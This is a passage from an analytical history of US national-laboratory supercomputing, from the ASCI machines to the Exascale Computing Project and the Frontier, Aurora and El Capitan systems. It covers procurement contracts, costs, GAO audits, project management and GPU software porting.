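The request for proposals, issued in February 1996, was for a machine of 3 teraFLOP/s. The request had some mandatory requirements and a longer list of targets, and the evaluators judged each proposal by how well it met the targets as a whole. Several targets were ratios. For example, the laboratories wanted 0.5 to 1 byte of memory for each FLOP/s of processing speed, or 1.5 to 3 terabytes for the whole machine. Vendors could trade one component against another within these ranges, but they could not add fast processors without the means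 to supply them with data. The machine also had to sustain 1 teraFLOP/s on a fluid-flow simulation code, which was closer to the laboratories' real work than Linpack.

Two proposals stood out. IBM offered to enlarge a parallel computer it already made. Silicon Graphics (SGI) wanted to connect 4,096 processors to a single shared memory, so that programmers would not have to write instructions for passing data between processors. The budget covered one machine, but Reis and Weigand bought both and found the money later. They wanted a second machine in case one failed, and because networks were not yet secure enough for weapons scientists at one laboratory to work on a computer at another.

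Most people at Livermore preferred SGI's design. Their new head of computing, David Cooper, argued that the laboratory was too far behind to take the risk, and Livermore accepted IBM's machine, Blue Pacific. SGI's machine, Blue Mountain, went to Los Alamos.

Both systems were fully in place by early 1999, though not quite as proposed. Blue Mountain consisted of 48 separate computers with 128 processors each, so it lacked the single memory that had made SGI's proposal attractive. The laboratories also compromised on processor types and network speeds. SGI would have been in default under a rigid contract. The flexible contract avoided that but presumably left the programmers at Los Alamos with extra work.

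In the Top500 list of November 1999, Blue Pacific ran Linpack at 2.1 teraFLOP/s and Blue Mountain at 1.6. Larzelere writes that both passed 3 teraFLOP/s on Linpack, but only their theoretical peaks were that high. Tech Monitor gives those peaks as 3.9 and 3.1 teraFLOP/s, so both machines sustained a little over half of peak, while the upgraded Red managed about three quarters. Part of the difference may have come from using equipment designed for commercial customers. Linpack is a poor guide to performance on weapons codes, though, so the loss in practice could have been larger or smaller.

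### Purple and BlueGene/L

While negotiating for Blue Pacific, Livermore and IBM agreed to look for a new solution together if IBM could not deliver something. Mark Seager, Livermore's main technical negotiator, made this a standard clause. The draft contract for Purple required the vendor to make only "reasonable efforts" to meet the specification and schedule. If the vendor fell short, the two sides would renegotiate the work and, if necessary, the price. Another clause let either side leave without heavy penalties if those talks failed. Intel had carried most of the risk that Red would be slow, but Livermore shared such risks with IBM. Larzelere thinks companies might not have signed otherwise, because the machines depended on components that did not yet exist.

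Purple was the 100-teraFLOP/s machine that ASCI had been aiming for since 1994. Livermore originally scheduled delivery for around October 2004, but the negotiations ran long, and IBM shipped it in the summer of 2005. It had nearly 12,300 processors and descended directly from Blue Pacific, so existing weapons codes were easy to move to it. Seager had some bargaining power because Livermore was also buying a cluster built from PC parts with money from other programs. The cluster's success helped persuade IBM to supply a cheaper early system.

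BlueGene/L started by accident in 2000, when Seager and Dave Nowak visited an IBM research center to look at networks and heard about a computer that researchers there were designing for Columbia University. It was meant for a single kind of calculation in particle physics. A version for ASCI would need tens of thousands of processors, and nobody had yet programmed more than a few thousand at once, so the other laboratories were doubtful. An outside panel recommended going ahead with research, and in November 2001 Livermore gave IBM a research contract that did not commit anyone to a full machine. The next year IBM offered the full machine as an option in its bid for Purple.

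By October 2005, BlueGene/L had 131,072 processors and ran Linpack at 280.6 teraFLOP/s. Its designers had aimed for a peak of 360 teraFLOP/s on less than 1 megawatt, while Tech Monitor reported that Purple would need 4.7 megawatts for 100 teraFLOP/s. On these plans, BlueGene/L would deliver about 17 times as much peak speed per megawatt as Purple. But it could not replace Purple, because it suited only problems that could be divided among tens of thousands of processors.

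### The power problem

In a 2008 study for DARPA, Peter Kogge's group also ranked electric power as the hardest of four obstacles to exascale computing, followed by memory and storage, parallelism, and reliability.

Kogge's group limited an exascale machine to 20 megawatts. *Frontier* (2023), a technical paper about the first exascale computer, explains the limit. When the group set it, a supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, which came to about $20 million a year. The Department of Energy's rule of thumb was that 1 megawatt cost $1 million a year. At 20 megawatts, electricity would therefore cost as much as the machine, and the group did not want it to cost more.

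Spread over 10^18 operations a second, 20 megawatts leaves

20 × 10^6 ÷ 10^18 = 20 × 10^−12 joules,

or 20 picojoules, for each operation. This has to cover the arithmetic and also the operation's share of storing and moving data. Kogge's group tried several designs, including one that it built up from individual arithmetic units, and found that they would need between 68 and 155 megawatts. Machines then under construction were much worse. IEEE Spectrum (2011) took the example of Blue Waters, a computer in Illinois that would use 15 megawatts to deliver 10 petaFLOP/s. A hundred of them would have reached an exaFLOP/s on 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

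Chipmakers could no longer count on smaller transistors to solve the problem. For decades each new generation of transistors had used proportionally less power, so processors could run faster without overheating. This stopped in the early 2000s, and clock speeds stalled at around a billion steps a second, so the only way to perform 10^18 operations a second was to do about a billion of them at the same time. Few programs could be divided so finely, and most of the applications that Kogge's group examined drew on data scattered around memory, which takes time and energy to fetch.

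A machine with that many parts would also break down often. Long calculations save their state at intervals so that they can resume after a fault. Al Geist, the chief technology officer for Frontier, recalled the fear that failures might come faster than the machine could save its work, in which case a long calculation would never finish.

### Paying for research before buying

In 2011 the Department of Energy asked companies what research it would take to reach exascale by 2019 or 2020. It wanted 1 exaFLOP/s on 20 megawatts, 300 petaFLOP/s on problems less regular than Linpack, and 128 petabytes of memory. According to *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023), the department worried that the technology might prove impossible, or might arrive too late because the companies' other customers had different priorities.

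Quinn (2012) presented the laboratories' case to an advisory committee, warning that they might soon have to buy nine or ten times as much hardware to make their applications run two or three times faster. Memory was not keeping up with processors, so a large part of the added arithmetic capacity would go unused. The laboratories responded by paying vendors for research years before buying anything from them, as Livermore had done with BlueGene/L. They finished the first work statement on March 16, 2012, and signed contracts on June 29.

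| Program | Year | Public money | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | $62.5 million | AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Whamcloud |
| DesignForward | 2013 | $25.4 million | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia |
| PathForward | 2017 | $258 million | AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Intel, Nvidia |

The two FastForward programs covered processors, memory and, at first, storage (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Fast Forward*). DesignForward concentrated on the networks connecting these components (Bashor, 2013, *DOE Awards $25.4 Million in Contracts for Exascale Supercomputer Interconnect Design*). The Exascale Computing Project's PathForward covered both components and networks over three years.

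The Department of Energy (2017) required PathForward's six companies to pay at least 40 percent of the cost of their projects. The government put in $258 million, so the companies put in at least $172 million, for a total of at least $430 million.

The awards in the table total about $445 million, excluding a fifth program, DesignForward 2. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021) says only that the department spent "more than $300 million" on six companies over eight years.

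Quinn also said in the presentation that a company would bother with an award of less than $20 million because money for research is scarce. Quinn could not yet say why the results would ever become something the laboratories could buy, and called this "a problem that needs to be worked."

The vendors met all 267 PathForward milestones, according to *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024), the project's final report to its advisory committee. ECP would have counted 214 as a success. This is a good result for a research program, but meeting the milestones did not guarantee a finished product. IBM and Nvidia met theirs, but neither supplied the processors for any of the first three exascale machines. Intel also met its milestones, but the machine it was building for Argonne fell years behind schedule.

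### From AMD's research to Frontier

AMD took part in all five Forward programs. Its plans centered on combining central processing units (CPUs), which handle varied tasks, with graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once and use less energy per operation. In 2012 AMD's engineers proposed putting both in a single package with a common memory, with the CPU on top of three layers of GPU. Each package would provide 12 teraFLOP/s, so an exascale machine would need at least 83,334 of them, and probably more than 100,000 because none would run at full efficiency. That left at most 200 watts for each package.

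The engineers had revised this design three times by 2018. They soon gave up on adding a cheaper, slower type of memory, partly because of an experiment with the laboratories' programmers. AMD asked the programmers which data their codes used most, so that it could keep that data in the fast memory. The programmers' choices often did not help, because the processor already held copies of the same data in its cache, a small store next to the arithmetic units. Light-based connections and memory chips that do their own computing were not ready in time. The tall stacks of silicon trapped heat or were too hard to manufacture.

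Frontier, which the department ordered from Cray in 2019, keeps the CPU and the GPUs in separate packages. Each of its 9,408 nodes has one CPU and four GPU modules, and each module peaks at 47.9 teraFLOP/s, about four times what AMD had expected from a whole package in 2012. For the CPU, AMD reused the cores from its ordinary servers but designed a custom part to link them directly to the GPUs. Loh and colleagues also trace some of AMD's general products to this research, which examined what a GPU would look like without graphics circuits. AMD now sells a separate line of GPUs for scientific computing and AI.

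Cray's Slingshot network has a similar history. Diachin traces it from design work under the earlier Forward contracts to a finished switch and network card under PathForward. It extends Ethernet, the standard used in offices and data centers, with changes that reduce delays. On Frontier, the network cards attach to the GPU modules, so data can go from one module's memory to another node without passing through a CPU. HPE bought Cray in 2019, and all three exascale machines use Slingshot.

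In 2022 Frontier ran Linpack at 1.1 exaFLOP/s on 21.1 megawatts, or 19.2 megawatts per exaFLOP/s, just within the target. The machine occupies 74 cabinets, whereas Kogge (2009) had asked whether an exascale machine could fit into 500. However, it came two years later than the 2011 plan had called for, and its memory, about 1 terabyte per node, totals roughly 9.6 petabytes, a thirteenth of what the department had asked for. The *Frontier* paper explains that component costs did not fall nearly as fast as the growth in speed required.

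Frontier also benefits from much older public spending. Its main file system is Lustre. ASCI helped fund Lustre's development through an earlier program, also named PathForward, that began in 1997.

### Aurora and the three exascale machines

In 2012 Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore agreed to buy their next machines together. They chose two architectures so that a single vendor's failure would not leave all three without a new computer. Oak Ridge and Livermore took IBM machines with Nvidia GPUs. Argonne's machine, Aurora, was announced in April 2015. Intel was to deliver it in 2018 with a speed of 180 petaFLOP/s, using Knights Hill, a processor still in development.

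Intel canceled Knights Hill in 2017. The department and Intel then agreed on a much larger machine rather than a late one of the original size. Aurora would now be the country's first exascale computer, due in 2021, and would run on a new Intel GPU. Intel had little experience with large GPUs, and the new one was also late, partly because of manufacturing problems at Intel. In October 2021 Intel announced a charge of about $300 million connected with its federal business, which the trade press attributed to Aurora.

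Installation finished in June 2023. In May 2024, with 87 percent of the machine running, Aurora reached 1.012 exaFLOP/s. This was six years after the original planned delivery date, but more than five times the speed originally planned.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Livermore |
| Main contractor | Cray, now HPE | Intel | Cray, now HPE |
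| Processors in each node | 1 AMD CPU, 4 AMD GPU modules | 2 Intel CPUs, 6 Intel GPUs | 4 AMD packages, each with CPU and GPU |
| First Top500 result above 1 exaFLOP/s | May 2022 | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| Best Linpack speed | 1.353 exaFLOP/s | 1.012 exaFLOP/s | 1.809 exaFLOP/s |
| Power during Linpack | about 25 MW | about 39 MW | about 30 MW |
| Power per exaFLOP/s | about 18 MW | about 38 MW | about 16 MW |

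Aurora uses about twice as much power for its speed as the other two, and its total power use is nearly twice the 20-megawatt target. It compares better on the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. In May 2024 it led a mixed-precision version of Linpack with 10.6 exaFLOP/s, slightly ahead of Frontier's 10.2.

El Capitan is the most efficient of the three. Its processors combine CPU and GPU in one package with shared memory, as AMD had proposed in 2012. It was too early to use the idea in Frontier, but a second purchase a few years later gave AMD a chance to use it.

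Intel's charge suggests that the company had to absorb much of Aurora's extra cost. The government mostly lost time. ECP needed exascale machines to test its software before the project ended in 2024, and its teams did not get access to all of Aurora until November 2023. They used about 10.1 million node-hours on Frontier through the end of that year, but only 411,000 on Aurora in the months they had it. All 16 civilian applications that met ECP's targets ran on Frontier. If the department had bought only from Intel, ECP would probably have ended without properly testing its work.

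### What vendors would have built anyway

The public money probably got the machines built some years earlier and made them better suited to simulation. It is harder to argue that they would never have existed without it.

ASCI Red is the clearest evidence of the government's influence, since Intel left the market as soon as it had delivered the machine. But one of Red's critics, a university computer scientist, predicted in 1995 that someone would reach a teraFLOP/s by 1999 with shared-memory computers. If that prediction was right, ASCI brought the milestone forward by two to three years. Researchers were also learning to connect cheap PCs into clusters, which NASA had begun to explore in 1994. By 2005 such clusters made up 72 percent of the Top500. They were not a purely private alternative, since Livermore's first large cluster depended on Lustre and on a network technology that ASCI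 had helped to develop.

The most important technology at exascale, the GPU, came from computer games. Oak Ridge put Nvidia's GPUs into its Titan machine in 2012, when the first FastForward contracts were just starting. Geist told the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility that exascale had needed none of the exotic technology in the 2008 report and had come through "very incremental steps." But he said this in 2021, after almost a decade of research contracts, and some of those steps may have looked small because the government had already paid for the work.

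The vendors' own statements also suggest that the funding sped up work already under way. In the Exascale Computing Project's *PathForward Vendors Weigh In on Funding Announcement*, Nvidia said that it had been developing more efficient GPUs for over a decade and that the new contract would "help accelerate" this. IBM used the same words about its existing product plan. Companies thanking the government for money have reason to exaggerate its importance, which makes this modest description more credible. However, Nvidia had five earlier contracts with the department, so its decade of research was not entirely privately funded.

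The awards were also small next to the companies' own spending. AMD received $12.6 million in 2012, $3.1 million in 2013 (AMD 2013) and $32 million in 2014, while its whole research budget was about $1 billion a year. Contracts of that size could pay for a research team and direct it toward the laboratories' problems, but they could not pay for developing a processor.

Energy efficiency offers a rough test of what the market would have produced without the government, because every large buyer of computers wants efficient machines. In June 2022 a small test version of Frontier was the most efficient supercomputer in the world. That November it was overtaken by a machine in New York with Nvidia's latest GPUs, which the company had designed mainly for AI. Commercial demand would therefore probably have produced chips efficient enough for a 20-megawatt exascale machine at about the same time.

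Those chips might have been less useful for simulation, because most of the laboratories' codes need 64-bit numbers and AI does not. AMD doubled the 64-bit speed of each chip in Frontier's GPUs over the previous generation, an improvement that few customers outside scientific computing had a use for.

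## What the programs cost and how spending was controlled

ASCI and ECP both spent most of their budgets on the scientists and programmers who wrote the software, and the smaller part on contracts with computer companies.

### ASCI's $5.2 billion

Larzelere puts ASCI's spending in its first decade at over $5.2 billion, roughly $10 billion in 2026 dollars, and writes that more than 80 percent of it supported people doing research. The most detailed breakdown is a forecast for fiscal years 1996 to 2004 in *Nuclear Weapons* (1999), GAO's audit of the program.

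| Purpose | Forecast cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software and infrastructure | $3,937 million | 75% |
| Computers | $776 million | 15% |
| New buildings | $251 million | 5% |
| University research | $218 million | 4% |
| Coordination between the laboratories | $60 million | 1% |

The first line paid for people and for infrastructure, which included equipment for storing and displaying data. Adding university research and coordination to that line gives 80 percent, which may be the source of Larzelere's share. The table also adds up to $5.2 billion, although it covers nine fiscal years and Larzelere's decade covers ten. Larzelere may have used the forecast instead of final accounts. If so, ASCI probably spent somewhat more than $5.2 billion.

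In 1995 the Department of Energy expected ASCI to cost $1.7 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2001. By 1999 its estimate for the same years had risen about 70 percent, to $2.9 billion. The department told GAO that almost all of the increase came from a larger scope. It had based its first budget on a goal of increasing computing power 1,000-fold. After President Clinton decided in August 1995 to seek a complete test ban, the department raised the goal to 100,000-fold and expected better software to provide a factor of ten of that increase.

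GAO accepted part of this explanation but also blamed poor estimates. The department had planned for one ASCI Blue machine and then bought two. Together they cost almost $220 million, so the second added roughly $110 million. The department had also overlooked how hard it would be to display the results of three-dimensional simulations, work that would cost more than $87 million through 2004. These two mistakes explain about $200 million, or a sixth of the increase.

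Some of the rest of the increase may have come from a change in bookkeeping. The request for fiscal year 1999 was $516 million, of which $156 million was for "stockpile computing", which included the laboratories' existing computer centers. If the 1995 estimate left these centers out, they could account for about $470 million of the increase over three years.

The department's explanation is also incomplete. Livermore's 100-teraFLOP/s estimate dated from 1994, before the decision on the treaty, so the first budget was too small for what the laboratories already thought they needed. The treaty gave the department a reason to ask for the rest. On this evidence, the increase came mostly from a change of scope. But the department did not track the cost of individual projects, so nobody could rule out overruns within them.

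### What the machines cost

The prices below are contract values or official estimates, and they may not all cover the same services. The 2026 prices are approximate and assume that US consumer prices have risen by a factor of about 2.1 since 1996, 2.0 since 1999 and 1.3 since 2019.

| Machine | Year | Speed | Price at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.338 teraFLOP/s | about $55 million | about $115 million |
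| Blue Pacific and Blue Mountain | 1999 | 3.7 teraFLOP/s together | almost $220 million | about $440 million |
| Three machines planned in 1999 | 2000–2004 | 140 teraFLOP/s together (planned) | about $500 million | about $1 billion |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.353 exaFLOP/s | more than $600 million | more than $780 million |
| Aurora | 2024 | 1.012 exaFLOP/s | more than $500 million | more than $650 million |
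| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.809 exaFLOP/s | $600 million | about $780 million |

The speeds are Linpack results, except those of the planned machines. ASCI Red's price comes from GAO's *Information Technology* (1998). The estimate for the three planned machines (10, 30 and 100 teraFLOP/s) is GAO's $776 million minus the cost of the first three computers. Frontier's and Aurora's prices are those announced in 2019. NNSA (2020) gave El Capitan's price in testimony to Congress, well before delivery.

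Dividing price by speed gives the cost of one teraFLOP/s in 2026 dollars:

- ASCI Red: $115 million ÷ 1.338 ≈ $86 million
- The two Blue machines: $440 million ÷ 3.7 ≈ $119 million
- El Capitan: $780 million ÷ 1,809,000 ≈ $430

The Blue machines came two years after Red but cost more per teraFLOP/s, partly because they sustained a smaller share of their peak speed. Measured by peak speed, all three machines cost about $31 million per teraFLOP/s, not adjusted for inflation.

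Between Red and El Capitan, the cost of a teraFLOP/s fell by a factor of about 200,000, halving roughly every 19 months. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, so there is little sign that the programs lowered the cost of computing faster than the industry would have. The government got much of its lead by buying bigger machines. El Capitan is 1.35 million times faster than Red and cost nearly seven times as much after inflation.

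### ECP and the Exascale Computing Initiative

ECP's approved cost was $1,812.3 million, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023). The Office of Science's share was $1,326.2 million, which leaves about $486 million for NNSA. Applications took about 43 percent of the Office of Science's share, and hardware research and shared software each took about a quarter. The remaining 7 percent went to planning and project management.

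The wider Exascale Computing Initiative does not appear to have a published total. Adding the three machine contracts to ECP gives

$1.8 billion + $0.6 billion + $0.5 billion + $0.6 billion = $3.5 billion.

This sum is a minimum, because two of the contracts were worth more than the rounded figures and the cost of preparing the buildings is left out. It includes vendor engineering only where a machine contract covered it.

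Much of the initiative's annual budget lay outside ECP. The President asked for $636 million for fiscal year 2019. *Presidents Budget Requests $636 Million for US Exascale Computing* (Feldman 2018) puts this at $376 million above the 2017 level. According to *Exascale USA* (Larzelere 2018), the Office of Science would get $233 million for ECP and $240 million for vendor engineering and machines at its computing facilities, while NNSA would get $116 million for research and development and $47 million for infrastructure. The House Appropriations Committee approved $613 million in total but complained that it had not received enough detail about what the machines would cost.

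The request for fiscal year 2020 rose to $809 million, according to HPCwire's *Trump's 2020 Budget Spares DOE-Funded HPC but Slams NSF and NIH* (2019). These figures are requests, which can differ from what Congress provides and what the laboratories spend.

ECP's approved cost of $1.8 billion is unrelated to the $1.8 billion that the department said in 2018 it might spend on new exascale machines, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. In March 2018 the department formally removed the purchase of the machines from ECP's scope and left it to the computing facilities.

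Cost figures also differ because the project spent some of its money in later years than Congress provided it. By the end of fiscal year 2021, Congress had provided $1,106 million of the Office of Science's share, and the project had spent $842 million. In fiscal year 2023, the project received $77 million and expected to spend $240 million, so using the appropriation as that year's cost would understate it by a factor of about three.

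### Running costs

The Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier had a budget of $255 million in fiscal year 2023, and Argonne's had $175 million, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024). These budgets cover staff, user support, power and space, as well as older machines and planning for new ones. Five years at Oak Ridge's 2023 level would cost about $1.3 billion, roughly twice Frontier's contract price.

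Adding these budgets to the machine prices would count some money twice, because the facilities lease some of their computers. For fiscal year 2025 the department asked for $40 million more for Argonne than in 2023, largely to lease and run Aurora.

Electricity is a smaller expense. By the department's old rule of thumb of $1 million per megawatt per year, Frontier's 25 megawatts would cost about $25 million a year, or a tenth of Oak Ridge's budget. Aurora's 39 megawatts would take almost a fifth of the budget requested for Argonne in 2025. Both estimates are probably too high at that price, because they use the power drawn while running the Linpack benchmark, which keeps the processors busier than most scientific codes do. In its budget documents, the department credits ECP with helping to launch exascale systems that use less than 20 megawatts, but all three machines draw more than that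 when they run Linpack.

### The 1998 audit of DOE's supercomputers

Operating costs already exceeded purchase costs in the 1990s. A GAO review requested by House Budget Committee chairman John Kasich found that seven Department of Energy laboratories spent $826 million on supercomputers in fiscal years 1994 to 1997. They spent about $300 million on 35 machines and $526 million on operations. The laboratories owned 42 supercomputers, with about 17 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and planned to nearly triple their capacity within three years.

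GAO found that the laboratories had used only 59 percent of their available processor time in 1997. The rate ranged from 31 percent at one laboratory to 75 percent at Lawrence Berkeley, which served researchers across the country. The unused capacity was about 1.7 teraFLOP/s, and the department planned to add another 1 teraFLOP/s in 1998.

GAO also questioned whether the laboratories needed such large machines. The department had said it needed them to run very large simulations, but fewer than 5 percent of the jobs on the biggest computers used more than half of the processors. The department replied that such jobs accounted for over 80 percent of the use of ASCI Red. GAO called this true but misleading, because ASCI Red was busy only 43 percent of the time, so large jobs took up about 34 percent of the available time.

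The department was right about the number of jobs. A laboratory may run hundreds of short tests before one large simulation, so counting jobs understates the importance of large simulations. Some idle time is also unavoidable on a machine meant for large jobs, because processors must wait until enough others are free. The department thought parallel machines were effectively full well below 70 percent utilization. 1997 was also Red's first year of service. Even so, 43 percent was low, and GAO asked only that the laboratories get closer to the 70 to 75 percent that some of them already achieved.

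The department's other reason for not sharing more was secrecy. But Sandia had required that Red be able to switch between classified and unclassified work in under 30 minutes, so the laboratories had planned for some sharing from the beginning.

GAO's most serious finding was that nobody in the Department of Energy knew how many supercomputers it had, what they cost or how heavily the laboratories used them. In September 1995, the department had stopped collecting data on their use to reduce paperwork. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required federal agencies to manage their computers as investments, but the department's program offices regarded supercomputers as research tools and wanted to keep control of them. GAO recommended bringing supercomputers under the department's general review and checking for spare capacity before each purchase. The department generally disagreed with the findings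 and recommendations.

### The 1999 audit of ASCI

A year later GAO examined ASCI itself, at the request of Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House subcommittee on military procurement. ASCI's managers had never updated its main plan, which dated from 1996. They had since changed many of the software milestones without clearly recording when or why.

One milestone, called "micro-aging", was due in 1997. Los Alamos officials had not heard of it and thought it belonged to Sandia. Sandia officials believed they had met it but could not say exactly what it had required. GAO found one properly defined milestone, a prototype three-dimensional simulation of a weapon's primary. Otherwise, managers mostly relied on their own judgment to decide whether work was complete.

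A lack of milestones could also hide delays. A major software project at Sandia was six months late and was holding up dependent projects. Yet its records showed that it had met most of its milestones, because some important tasks had no milestones. Sandia's officials told GAO that half of their software projects were delayed.

Hardware was easier to check because the contracts specified tests, but public announcements were not always reliable. The department announced a world record for sustained speed at Los Alamos. GAO found that the department had used a much easier test than the one in the contract, which would have given half the speed.

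The department tracked each laboratory's total monthly spending but did not compare the planned and actual costs of individual projects. It said it relied on the laboratories to do this, but a manager at one of them said the laboratory tracked only technical progress.

GAO recommended that the department set up a proper system for planning and tracking progress, track costs for each project, and designate ASCI a "strategic system", which would bring oversight at the department's highest level. In a reply sent by Reis, the department agreed to improve its planning but rejected the other two recommendations. It argued that research needed some budget flexibility and that the strategic designation was meant for physical assets.

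The department also disputed some of the evidence. It attributed nearly all of the contradictions between milestone lists to a printing error that had shifted the dates on a chart. Such an error could explain conflicting dates, but not why officials could not say what a milestone required. The department also quoted an expert panel that had reviewed ASCI in March 1999 and was "impressed with the good job" its managers were doing.

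The department then defined criteria for all critical milestones and began quarterly progress reports. It took no action on the other two recommendations, but GAO's website lists all three as "Closed – Implemented". ASCI still delivered its main machine and reached its 100-teraFLOP/s goal in 2005, but poor tracking made it impossible to know whether the program could have done the same work for less money.

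### Managing ECP like a construction project

The department managed ECP under much stricter controls. It applied Order 413.3B, its rules for acquiring capital assets such as buildings and particle accelerators. In 1999 the department had argued that ASCI did not belong under special oversight because it was not a physical asset. ECP built nothing physical either, but its budget forms listed a useful life of seven years and a 2031 start date for decommissioning.

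Under these rules, senior officials had to approve the project at several points. They accepted the need for it in July 2016 and its general approach in January 2017. In February 2020 they approved the baseline, which set the work, cost and completion date they would judge the project against. They approved its completion in 2024.

The department says that ECP finished under budget and ahead of schedule. This is an achievement for such a large software project, but the baseline for that comparison was set more than three years after the project started. By then, the managers had finished most of the early research and knew much more about the work. A baseline set in 2016 would have been a much harder test, although it might also have locked the project into bad guesses.

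Projects of this kind commonly measure progress by earned value, which compares the work a team has finished with both its schedule and its spending. Suppose a software team has $12 million and a year to finish 12 equal pieces of work. After six months, it has finished five pieces and spent $5.5 million.

| Measure | Meaning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Budgeted cost of the work due by now | $6 million |
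| Earned value | Budgeted cost of the work actually finished | $5 million |
| Actual cost | Money spent so far | $5.5 million |

The team is one piece behind schedule, and it has spent $5.5 million on work that should have cost $5 million. If it continues at the same efficiency, the whole job will cost

$12 million × 5.5 ÷ 5 = $13.2 million.

An official who looked only at total spending would see $5.5 million against a planned $6 million and conclude that the team was saving money. GAO had found this weakness in the department's oversight of ASCI. Earned value also has a weakness in research, because a team gets full credit for finishing planned work even if the result is useless.

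A formal project also holds back some money as contingency to cover problems its managers cannot predict. For example, the department's preliminary estimate for its next large computing project, a $305 million data facility, includes $107 million of contingency. Schedules can have a similar reserve. When Aurora was late, ECP extended its technical work by three months without moving its official completion date.

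### What the controls gained and cost

Doug Kothe, who became ECP's director in 2017, called stable funding on this scale over so many years a "game-changer", particularly for applications, in his talk *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe, 2025). He said clear milestones gave the teams urgency and shared targets gave them a reason to work together. The project's leaders could change its scope and move money, including from the contingency reserve, which helped them adapt during the COVID pandemic.

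Formal management also made ECP easier to fund. According to Kothe, Congress and the White House budget office like projects with measurable results and regular reports on cost and schedule. ECP was also exempt from charges that research programs normally pay to support small businesses and the laboratories' own research. Kothe counts this as a saving of 10 percent. The exemption gave ECP more to spend but saved taxpayers nothing, because the activities those charges support received less.

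Kothe's rough guess, which he marks with a question mark, is that unnecessary rules and procedures added about 10 percent to ECP's cost and duration, or around $180 million and eight months. He says the leadership team was mostly unavailable for two or three months before each outside review, there were too many reports and meetings, and many teams found ECP money "painful" to have in the early years. Kothe ran the project and is proud of it, so his complaints are probably more reliable than his praise.

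The fixed scope also made the project harder to change. People treated the 2016 statement of its purpose as "Commandments", in Kothe's word, and very detailed milestones could discourage new ideas. AI advanced quickly during ECP's later years, but the project put less than 5 percent of its money into it. The leaders took six months to persuade their sponsors to start any formal AI work, then gave eight laboratories $500,000 each and let them organize themselves. Kothe thinks ECP could have moved into AI more aggressively, but not by dropping other work, and wonders whether it should have asked for more time and money.

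As a project, ECP also had to end. Its leaders wanted its software work to continue with steady funding, like NNSA's computing program, but ECP closed without a formal next phase. NNSA's program, which grew out of ASCI, still had a budget of about $720 million in 2018, according to Exchange Monitor. That was close to ASCI's $747 million in 2001, but about a third less after inflation.

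## How the Exascale Computing Project built software and measured success

ECP put most of its money into software because existing scientific programs would have left most of an exascale machine idle. Diachin (2019) told an advisory committee that theoretical speed "does us no good if real applications can't make use of it." Frontier gets nearly all of its speed from GPUs, and a program written only for CPUs cannot use them. *Porting WarpX to GPU-accelerated platforms* (Myers, Almgren and colleagues, 2021) reports that a plasma simulation on Summit, Oak Ridge's previous flagship, ran 30 times faster with the machine's Nvidia GPUs than on its CPUs alone.

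Moving a program to GPUs requires changing how it works as well as translating its code. Summit's GPUs had 440 terabytes of memory in total, less than half as much as Cori, an older CPU machine at Lawrence Berkeley, so a simulation that filled Cori did not fit on them. WarpX, the plasma code in this test, had stored the electric and magnetic fields at the position of every particle. Its programmers stopped storing these values and had the GPUs recalculate them when needed. This reduced memory use by a factor of 1.6 and made the program about 25 percent faster, because the GPUs could redo the arithmetic faster than they could fetch the stored results.

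### Applications, co-design centers and shared libraries

ECP supported 24 applications, six co-design centers and about 70 shared software products. Each application team had a "challenge problem", a simulation that mattered to the department and was too large for the computers of 2016. According to Alexander, Almgren and colleagues (2020), in *Exascale applications*, outside experts checked that each problem was significant and needed an exascale machine. ECP also wanted a range of scientific fields and types of computation.

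The laboratories had sent in 150 short proposals, and ECP picked about 25. Kothe calls the result a "grab bag" with no single "killer app", spread thinly across ten of the department's program offices. ECP therefore needed a way to compare progress across projects as different as simulating wind farms and exploding stars.

The co-design centers wrote software for patterns of computation that many applications share. One center, AMReX, handled adaptive meshes, which divide a simulated object into cells of different sizes. If one end of a metal bar is heated, the temperature changes quickly near that end and hardly at all elsewhere, so a program can save work by using small cells only near the heated end. Tracking such a mesh across thousands of GPUs is difficult, and teams working on particle accelerators, combustion, cosmology and wind farms all used AMReX instead of writing their own version.

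Another center worked on handling programs' output. Alexander and colleagues expected exascale machines to perform 10^18 operations a second but write only 10^12 bytes a second to disk, or one byte for every million operations. Programs therefore had to analyze or compress most results while running. The remaining centers covered particles, finite elements (a way of dividing up irregular shapes), networks and machine learning.

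The shared products included mathematical libraries, programming systems, visualization software and debugging tools. ECP's counts of these products vary between 70 and 76, probably because some include the six centers.

An application that plans the operation of the power grid shows why ECP funded the libraries and the applications together. It has to solve long sequences of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero and the others follow no obvious pattern, and existing GPU solvers did badly on such problems. Siegel, Draeger and colleagues (2022) report in *Application Results on Early Exascale Hardware* that in late 2021 ECP's leaders and outside experts estimated the chances of success for 21 civilian applications and rated only this one a "tossup". The teams behind two libraries, SuperLU and Ginkgo, then worked with the grid team on solvers that run entirely on the GPU. Diachin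 lists the grid application among those that had run their challenge problem by February 2024.

### One loop for three makes of processor

Summit used Nvidia GPUs, Frontier uses AMD's and Aurora uses Intel's. Nvidia's preferred programming system is CUDA, AMD's is HIP and Intel's is SYCL. A team that wrote directly for all three would have to maintain three versions of its program.

Portability libraries such as Kokkos, which came out of the weapons laboratories, avoid most of this work. With Kokkos, the rule for the heated bar looks like this:

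```
Kokkos::parallel_for(Kokkos::RangePolicy<>(1, n - 1),
  KOKKOS_LAMBDA(int i) {
    T_new(i) = T(i) + k * (T(i-1) - 2*T(i) + T(i+1));
  });
```

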